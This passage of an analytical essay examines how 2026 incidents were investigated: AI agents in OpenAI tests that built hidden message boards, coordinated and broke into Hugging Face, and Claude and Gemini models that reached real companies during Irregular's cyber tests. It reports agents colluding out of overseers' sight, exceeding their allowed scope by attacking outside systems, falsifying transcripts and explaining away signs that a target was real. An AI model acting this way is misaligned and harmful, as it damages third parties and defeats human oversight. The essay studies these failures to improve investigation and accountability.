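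But OpenAI also held that evidence on 21 July and still reported that the agents wanted solutions. It had millions of words of transcript, but nobody had yet looked closely at why the agents kept going after they had the flags.

The investigators also asked different questions. Hugging Face wanted to know how the intruder had got in, what it had touched and how to shut it out. OpenAI's August report covers the model's training and events as far back as April, so it could include warnings that a security team focused on July would have had no reason to look for. METR had agreed to examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its report has by far the most detail on those subjects but almost nothing on the May sighting, because virtually everything METR read dated from 7 July or later.

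Differences in timing, evidence and questions don't explain every gap between the accounts. OpenAI's technical report states that in the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas on the package server that agents had used for their message board. OpenAI's notice of 21 July and its updates of 28 and 29 July don't mention any communication between agents. The report was written with hindsight, so the responders may not have understood at the time what they were disabling. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI still didn't understand by the end of the month, because METR had by then agreed to investigate whether the agents had collaborated. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI knew about the communication and chose, perhaps prudently, not to disclose it until it had finished more of its review.

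### What an early report could have contained

If OpenAI had completed a detailed form on 21 July, it could have listed the break-in to its package server under earlier related events. Responders had discovered that break-in on 5 July and opened an incident for it, and the team's records would also have included the alert of 27 June. The form could also have had fields for when OpenAI detected the attack and whether several AI agents had acted together. Readers would then have learned on the first day that OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening and that its agents had broken into its own server a few weeks earlier.

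It is less certain that a form would have captured the May sighting, because another team had made it and the person filling in the form would have had to know whom to ask. No form could have captured the number of agents involved, their interest in the scorer, the falsified transcripts or what happened in training, because nobody had done the analysis yet.

Reporting rules make a similar division. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, lets the root cause analysis come after the first report. Whether the Code would apply to an attack by a model that its developer never released is a separate question.

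The notices of July 2026 were public statements, not statutory reports, so they don't prove that formal incident reports miss what reviews find. The companies wrote them for customers, security teams and the press, and could choose what to include. A confidential notice to an authority might have been much fuller or much shorter. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Neither company's first notice mentions a filing under an AI incident law, nor does OpenAI's August report. But a company can file such a notice without telling the public, so it is not known whether either company filed one or what it contained.

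Public databases had even less information. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 20 July in its incident monitor, summarises the attack accurately and attributes it to "an autonomous AI agent", because OpenAI did not disclose its involvement until the next day.

### What remains unexplained

Even after two reports in August, several important questions have no public answer:

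- Did the team that saw the message board in late May tell anyone, and if not, why not?
- What did the on-call staff know on 27 June, and why did they think that the run could continue?
- Who approved the restart of the tests on 7 July, and did they know that agents had been behind the break-in?
- How did training produce the behaviour?
- Why did a large share of the agents stop at the same moment, around the start of 12 July?
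- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?

OpenAI partly explains the role of training. It found that agents tried to probe their surroundings more often as one training run progressed, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of exercises that taught agents to work in teams, which is plausible, but the increase alone doesn't show which exercises caused it.

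METR does not know why so many agents stopped at once. Those agents included every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards. METR thinks the lack of useful results also contributed to the drop. If the runs had lasted another day, the damage might have been worse.

A structured debrief or a blameless review could answer the questions about staff, which nobody can answer from logs. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signs. Its report came out three months after the May sighting and two months after the 27 June alert. If no one recorded the on-call staff's reasons at the time, some of the detail has probably been lost.

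### OpenAI's defence and its critics

Pressure on OpenAI began soon after its first notice. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for a fuller explanation, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would then publish a technical report. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table that week. Even after Hugging Face published its 23-page postmortem, Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on OpenAI to give its own account. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, was also still waiting for details of the escape.

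OpenAI's position in August combines an apology with a defence. It accepts that the incident "should never have occurred", that it was slow to act on early signs, and that the attack was a "warning shot" for the industry. It also attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents that drew them off course. The tests ran without the safeguards that protect its customers. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside systems during the same test more than a hundredfold. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

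The results with ChatGPT's safeguards are relevant to people who use OpenAI's products. They are less reassuring about research inside the company, where staff deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do. The claim about rarity is also weaker than it sounds. The attack on Hugging Face may have needed an unusual combination of conditions, but it was made possible by improvised message boards, which agents had built repeatedly since May. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had a general tendency to build them.

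OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack. People investigated it and decided to let the run continue. A better alarm would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently, and OpenAI has explained that decision less than any other part of the incident.

Critics have focused on who was allowed to investigate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after sufficiently serious incidents. METR, by contrast, praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. These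 views are compatible, because OpenAI was generous with transcripts but the agreement still kept outsiders from examining the human decisions made in May, June and July.

Observers also disagreed about how to characterize the incident. News coverage such as Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) presented it as a machine out of control. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objected that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI" and asked readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the METR team's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Dubach's distinction is useful whichever view is right, because METR has described in detail what the agents did, but the public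 knows much less about why OpenAI's staff and systems let them continue.

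## Independent investigations and the terms they work under

Even completely honest outside investigators can answer only the questions they are allowed to ask. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It did not allow METR to ask why staff let the agents' run continue on 27 June. METR says the agreement also left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

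### Six tests of independence

Readers can judge how independent an investigation was by asking six questions:

1. Who chose the investigators?
2. Who set their questions?
3. What evidence could they reach?
4. Who paid them?
5. Who controlled what they published?
6. Could the company end their access?

An investigation can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose Dana's employer asks a university team to look into the alert at 01:52. The team takes no fee and can publish whatever it likes, but the company gives it only the agent's transcript and asks only why the agent contacted the outside server. The team may write an excellent report on the agent without learning about the missing "pause" button. A paid consultant who could interview Dana might find out about it in an afternoon.

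Payment is probably the easiest of the six to check. METR relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. It also depends on them for access to unreleased models, which its accounts don't show, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse the next request. There is little sign that this has made METR timid, since it has published findings that were awkward for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

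The companies still choose who investigates them, which worries some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters story. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent of the developer, so they can't hold its shares or take its funding. Such rules exclude people with an obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still pass over a qualified investigator because it expects her to be harsh.

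### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's first notice, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. Companies would log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had reason to expect many incidents, since its Frontier Risk Report in May had documented 44, according to The Decoder. Agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

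METR sorts its questions into two groups. The first is about the extent and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models were involved, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people?
- Did separate copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

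The second group of questions is about causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, which could count how often similar incidents had occurred in training. METR adds that the most thorough investigations would benefit from ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether a model trained without it still misbehaves. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a company would probably agree to this only after a very serious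 incident.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. This is similar to the staged reports in the EU's Code of Practice, except that an outsider would do the work.

The proposal's main weakness is that nearly all its questions are about the model. It asks for interviews with staff, but none of the questions The Decoder lists is about why an engineer dismissed an alert or who approved restarting a test. A company could answer them all and still not know why its staff failed to intervene. To find out, it would need a debrief, a blameless review, or investigators with a broader remit.

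### What OpenAI allowed

METR's investigation at OpenAI, published a month later, met only part of what METR had proposed. The transcripts let METR answer most of the first group of questions, such as whether the agents had colluded. Without access to the main model, it could not test whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It could barely address the second group of questions because training was out of scope.

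According to METR, OpenAI also defined the period in scope for the incident, 7 to 13 July. That was a defensible choice for an investigation with only six days on site, since it covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. However, it excludes all three earlier warnings and ends before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. An investigator free to set the dates would surely have started earlier.

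The agreement also did not cover checking OpenAI's own technical report. METR did not vouch for that report, though readers could easily assume it had, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work in it. Readers still have to take OpenAI's word for the report's account of the early warnings.

### How the terms vary

METR has worked at Anthropic under several sets of terms, two of which became public within a week of each other in October 2026. The table compares those two with the August terms at OpenAI. The middle column comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the last from CNA's story.

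| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, review published on 20 October | Anthropic, access announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly on 7–13 July | One section of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| People | Three investigators, six days on site | Three authors | Six METR employees with office space and company hardware |
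| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and conversations with staff | The internal version of the risk report, and nothing else | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
| Out of reach | The main model; also training and staff decisions, which were out of scope | Everything outside the risk report | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
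| Publication | OpenAI could redact; METR noted redactions that mattered to its conclusions | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |

Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything in the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from the company but didn't alter their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and say METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the wider access.

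A veto can do harm even if a company never uses it. Reviewers may soften a draft because they know the company could block it, and readers of a published review can't tell whether the company has blocked others. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May was better protected. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

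The October access is much more generous than anything in the other two columns. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, and that it compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the access, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas the law requires bank inspectors to be there and a bank can't ask them to leave.

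METR is also the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

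Reaching this point took some bargaining. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are especially important after an incident because employees are less likely to tell an outsider about a manager's bad decision if the manager is in the room.

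Excluding legally privileged material may also matter more for incidents than for routine assessments. Companies often investigate serious failures under the direction of their lawyers, so METR may not be allowed to read the fullest internal account of an incident.

### What redaction hides

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. They cover how much AI is speeding up the company's research and aren't incident investigations, but they show what can happen when outsiders see a great deal and can publish only some of it.

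The main independent investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

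The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These public figures are weak grounds for a conclusion about risk, because they consist of a benchmark trend and people's estimates of their own productivity. METR relied more on evidence that readers can't see.

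METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word that a hidden log showed an agent deleting a file, but they need to see evidence that experts could reasonably interpret in different ways. The same would apply to an incident. METR and OpenAI initially gave different accounts of why agents attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders can weigh its account because METR published key messages and excerpts from the agents' reasoning. If OpenAI had redacted those, readers would have had no way to choose between the two accounts.

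The redactions are also hard to reconcile with the terms that Anthropic announced in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to METR, however, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information from the November reports. The two sides may have agreed on the terms of this assessment before the October announcement, since the work took 11 weeks and so must have begun in August. If Anthropic has the same broad right to redact the next report, its October promise limited redactions less than it seemed to.

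The other report shows what access can achieve despite redaction. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

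METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from the public version of the report alone, and METR might not have been able to publish its conclusion if Anthropic had held a veto.

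### The Claude incidents

The Indian Express distinguishes the November assessment from METR's inquiry into the year's hacking incidents, four of which involved Claude models. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by 23 November 2026. Its list of updates showed no report on them as of that date, though the list is incomplete, since it also leaves out the August investigation at OpenAI.

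For now, the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's own analysis, including the reruns of Mythos 5. Anthropic has already withdrawn one conclusion about what its models believed during these incidents. The correction is to its credit, but it also shows why outsiders should check the rest of the analysis.

### OpenAI's agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

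Another term would cause trouble in an incident investigation. Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an on-call engineer says that nobody on her shift had the authority to stop an expensive run. No log would record that, so Apollo might have no other way to establish it. If OpenAI declined to confirm her statement, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not the statement itself. This rule would keep out the kind of evidence that was missing in August, although Apollo's pilot isn't an incident investigation and OpenAI might agree to different terms for one.

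thezvi praises the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. He also argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge in September by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it signed with five other technology companies.

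### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport. Congress funds it, the president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them. Its investigators don't have to negotiate for access because the law lets them enter accident sites, examine records and equipment, and question witnesses under oath. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it.

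Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. It separated the two in the 1970s because an investigator may have to criticise the department. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, would be a bad choice to investigate a crash that happened partly because it had approved a poor design. The NTSB makes recommendations but has no power to make rules or impose fines. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and give reasons for rejecting any. The NTSB also doesn't decide who is legally liable, and a separate rule limits the use of its reports in court.

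An investigation still needs people who know how the aircraft works, and many of them work for the company that built it. Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in the accident to send technical experts. The parties usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and the FAA is automatically one of them. The experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator, with each group covering a subject such as the engines or the crew's actions. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. Parties can propose findings at the end, but the NTSB's own staff do the analysis and the board decides the probable cause.

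This arrangement has an obvious weakness. A manufacturer that expects to be sued has a reason to steer the investigation towards the pilots, and it knows the aircraft better than the NTSB does. The board can respond by restricting or removing a party. In June 2024, during the investigation of a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines flight, the NTSB sanctioned Boeing for sharing non-public information with journalists. Boeing kept its status as a party but lost access to the information that the investigation was producing. The balance of power here is the reverse of METR's: **the NTSB can shut out the company, whereas an AI company can shut out METR.**

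But legal powers can't recover evidence that doesn't exist. In the same investigation, the NTSB tried to find out who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and it had overwritten the security video. A similar board for AI would face the same problem if a company had deleted a model or hadn't recorded why the on-call staff let a run continue.

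### Should AI have a similar board?

The August investigation at OpenAI is a good argument for a board with the NTSB's powers. OpenAI cooperated, but METR still could not pursue the questions about staff. A board could have started with the May sighting, questioned the on-call staff under oath, and collected evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face together without waiting for either to volunteer it. It could also investigate companies that would never invite METR in. Voluntary investigations may give a misleading picture of the industry because the most secretive developers can decline them.

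A common objection to an independent board is that AI incidents are much less uniform than plane crashes. An airliner crash leaves wreckage and legally required flight recorders, and no doubt that something went wrong. AI agents have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and regulators don't agree on whether a near miss is an incident. Without a clear threshold, a board could spend its time on trivial cases, such as rude chatbots. These problems are a reason to define its remit narrowly, and perhaps to require better logs first, but not a strong reason to leave the most serious cases to the companies.

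Speed is a bigger difficulty. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, but a final one often takes one to two years. An aircraft may stay in service for decades, so a slow report can still prevent many accidents. An AI model may be obsolete before investigators finish. Findings about staffing, alerts and permissions would stay useful for longer, since a company can repeat the same mistakes with its next model.

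The board would also find it hard to protect secrets while getting the expertise it needs. Its staff would need to examine unreleased models and training methods, which competitors and foreign governments would want to steal. Few people outside the leading companies know how to do this work, and the companies pay far more than a government agency can. The party system would partly solve this because the developer would supply experts to work under the board's direction. But the board would then depend heavily on the company's explanation of its own model, and few independent engineers could challenge that explanation.

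Legal compulsion could also make staff and companies less open. METR found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and it might have learned less if every conversation had gone through a lawyer. But when access is voluntary, a company can limit its openness to the topics it has agreed to discuss. Voluntary access is probably better for studying an agent's reasoning when the developer is already cooperative, while a legal power is most useful for questions the developer would rather leave out.

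Any such board should also have a firm basis in law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up to study major hacks, could not issue subpoenas. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation.

### Bills and existing powers

Most American bills have taken other approaches. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a public database to which companies could voluntarily report AI incidents, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing and hand over material such as code and training data on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The government would use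 this access mainly to test models before release, rather than to find out how an incident happened.

California and New York require companies to report critical safety incidents, but neither state's law makes a company let in outside investigators after it files a report.

The EU has gone further with Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts wouldn't need the company's invitation. But they would work for the body that enforces the rules and can fine the company, so a developer's engineers would have less reason to speak freely to them than Boeing's engineers have for speaking freely to the NTSB.

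## Reviews that involve several organisations

An AI incident often involves several organisations' systems, and each organisation holds evidence that the others can't see. Even an expert with a legal right to enter one company would find only part of the record there.

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's transcripts, its training history and the reasons for staff decisions | What the agent's actions did to other people's machines |
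| Test builder | The design of the exercise and the network settings | How the developer trained the model |
| Cloud host | Records of which machines ran and what they connected to | What the traffic was for |
| Victim | The damage, and logs of what the intruder did | Who the intruder was and what it wanted |
| User | What they asked for and what they expected to happen | Most of the steps the agent took |

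The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package left traces with at least four organisations. Anthropic had the transcript, and Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the test environment. The public registry that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour, and a security firm ran it on a scanner that checks new packages for malware, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The registry could see that the upload was harmful but not that it came from a test. The security firm could have discovered the break-in to its own systems without learning that an AI model was responsible.

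### A rapid joint review, step by step

Suppose an outside firm built the environment for Dana's overnight test, and the server that the agent reached belongs to a dental clinic. A rapid review would bring together the AI company, the test builder, the cloud company that ran the machines and the clinic. There seems to be no standard procedure for AI incidents, but the way computer-security teams handle break-ins suggests six steps:

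1. Preserve the evidence. Each party stops its systems from deleting old logs and copies them before repairing anything. It also computes a digital fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file later.
2. Agree on a common clock. The parties convert every time to one time zone, then use events that two of them recorded to measure how far their clocks disagree.
3. Exchange identifiers. They compare details that could appear in more than one set of logs, such as internet addresses, account names and stolen credentials.
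4. Merge the timelines. They note whose record each entry came from and leave the gaps visible.
5. Record disputes. Where they disagree, they write down both versions and what evidence could settle the question.
6. Publish interim findings. In a short, dated account, they explain what they know, how sure they are and what they are still checking.

Organisations reviewing an incident together need to agree on a clock, because an uncorrected difference between their clocks can change who gets the blame. Suppose the AI company's log records the agent's first connection at 01:49 and the alert at 01:52. If the clinic's clock runs five minutes fast, its log records the same connection at 01:54. A reviewer who compared the clinic's time for the connection with the company's time for the alert would wrongly conclude that the agent got in after the alert, and that Dana could have kept it out by acting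 at once.

Organisations can exchange identifiers to check whether they are investigating the same event. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their inquiries through stolen credentials that both had found. Hugging Face also recognised a server name and an outside account. Organisations can often compare fingerprints of secrets such as credentials without revealing the secrets to each other.

The organisations are likely to disagree about what they told one another before the incident. The test builder may insist that it mentioned the open internet connection in an email, while the AI company thought the email was about a different test. If the reviewers write only that "there was a miscommunication", nobody will find out that the two companies had no shared document listing the settings for each test.

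The parties can't do much of a joint review quickly if they first have to negotiate what they may share, and logs can expire while they negotiate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's account of its own incidents, recommends agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. That is good advice, particularly for rival developers, who also have to consider competition law.

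### Anthropic's look-back search

A joint review can start only when somebody knows that an incident happened, and sometimes people discover one only by searching old records. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one such search.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified three break-ins, each at a different organisation. The break-ins involved six runs in total, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic notified Irregular, which had run all the test environments involved, and tried to reach the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest break-in dated from April,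 so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

Anthropic looked for evidence of internet access in tests that should have had none. Searching for attacks would have been useless, because the models were supposed to carry them out. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag much of the legitimate activity in such tests, and that the real intrusions usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. Other companies could copy Anthropic's approach by choosing a safety limit that leaves a clear trace when an agent crosses it, then searching for that trace.

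Reading a random sample would probably not have worked either. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from its tests, and that tests run by outside firms were the biggest gap in its monitoring.

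The first search was fast partly because Anthropic used an AI agent, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August because they were assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, the earliest known at Anthropic, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

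The much larger search that followed also covered training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Its breadth makes it more reassuring than the first, but a search can only cover records that still exist. A company that deletes its transcripts after a month could run the same search and truthfully report finding nothing.

### What changed between July and September

In July Anthropic thought that more advanced models might behave better, because only the most recent of the three had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic's later reruns weakened the case for this idea and for the view that the incidents were mainly a problem with the test environment.

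The September assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported both before, but considers these cases more serious.

The faults differed between models, which affects the remedy. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to go ahead. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, so a list alone would be a weaker safeguard for it.

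The assessment also uncovered a training decision that searching test transcripts could not have revealed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and leaving the obstacle alone. The version trained without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal range of variation. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic chose the version without them. It now thinks removing the exercises was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

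This reasonable-looking choice, made by people under commercial pressure to make a product pleasant to use, was a contributing factor. Neither Irregular nor the organisations that Claude attacked could have discovered it, and Anthropic's July account doesn't mention it. Anthropic also found that it had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Its staff would have had little reason to write such a test until they had seen those conditions arise by accident.

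### Four AI companies and one testing partner

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had been involved in an incident during an outside firm's tests, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) identifies the firm as Irregular. Meta had made a similar disclosure by 7 August. Semafor also reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

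Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google about this in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said nothing in public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. Google says it informed the companies and federal authorities. It thought the public didn't need to know, because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

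I don't find that reasoning convincing. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real target, but in most reruns it didn't stop. Unless Google has run similar experiments, it can't be confident that Gemini would stop next time. Google's decision also kept the case out of public databases. On 10 August, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), usefully grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as failures in Irregular's tests. It left out Google because nobody outside the companies and authorities involved knew that Google belonged in that group.

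The cases were similar in that the internet connection was open when it should have been closed, and in at least some tests the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. But the evidence about how this happened is split between companies. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Irregular controlled the network, and says that models also received the internal addresses where they would find the target. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. To explain it, a reviewer would have to compare Anthropic's instructions with Irregular's network settings and read the messages in which the companies arranged the tests.

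Their accounts also conflict. Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Withdrawing one exercise might be enough if Irregular is right, but if Anthropic is right, the fault lay in something the exercises shared, and any test built the same way would be suspect. Irregular may mean only the exercise with the unlucky company name, but its account doesn't make this clear.

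Irregular's post was also criticised in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several break-ins into a single incident, and that the post has no dates and names nobody responsible for the fixes, so an outsider can't check any of it. The UK's AI Security Institute had set a higher standard that month when it reported unauthorised activity by models in its own tests. It specified the models, the number of incidents and when staff detected them, and committed to an independent review.

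There is no public sign that the companies ever reviewed Irregular's set-up together. Anthropic carried out its search with Irregular, and Irregular worked with other customers on their disclosures, but each arrangement was separate and involved one developer. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers only the Claude incidents.

A joint review probably wouldn't have helped the companies find the incidents much sooner, because the long delay came before anyone knew there was an incident to review. From January to July, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that Claude was reaching real systems. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. If either company had noticed the access in January and Irregular had then checked the connection in all its tests, the break-ins in April and May might never have happened.

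Pooling records would have slightly improved the odds of finding an incident. If four developers had each read 1,000 runs at random, and incidents were equally common in each developer's runs, the chance that at least one developer would see an incident would have risen from 4% to about 16%. Checking the connection before each run would have taken less work and been much more reliable, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do that.

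A joint review would have made a bigger difference to what the public learned. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic. A joint report could have given the number of incidents, listed the developers affected, and established whether one exercise or several had failed.

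### The Cyber Safety Review Board

From 2022 until early 2025, the United States had a body for investigations like this, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up under an executive order by President Biden. The board brought together senior government officials and experts from private companies to study major computer-security incidents. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

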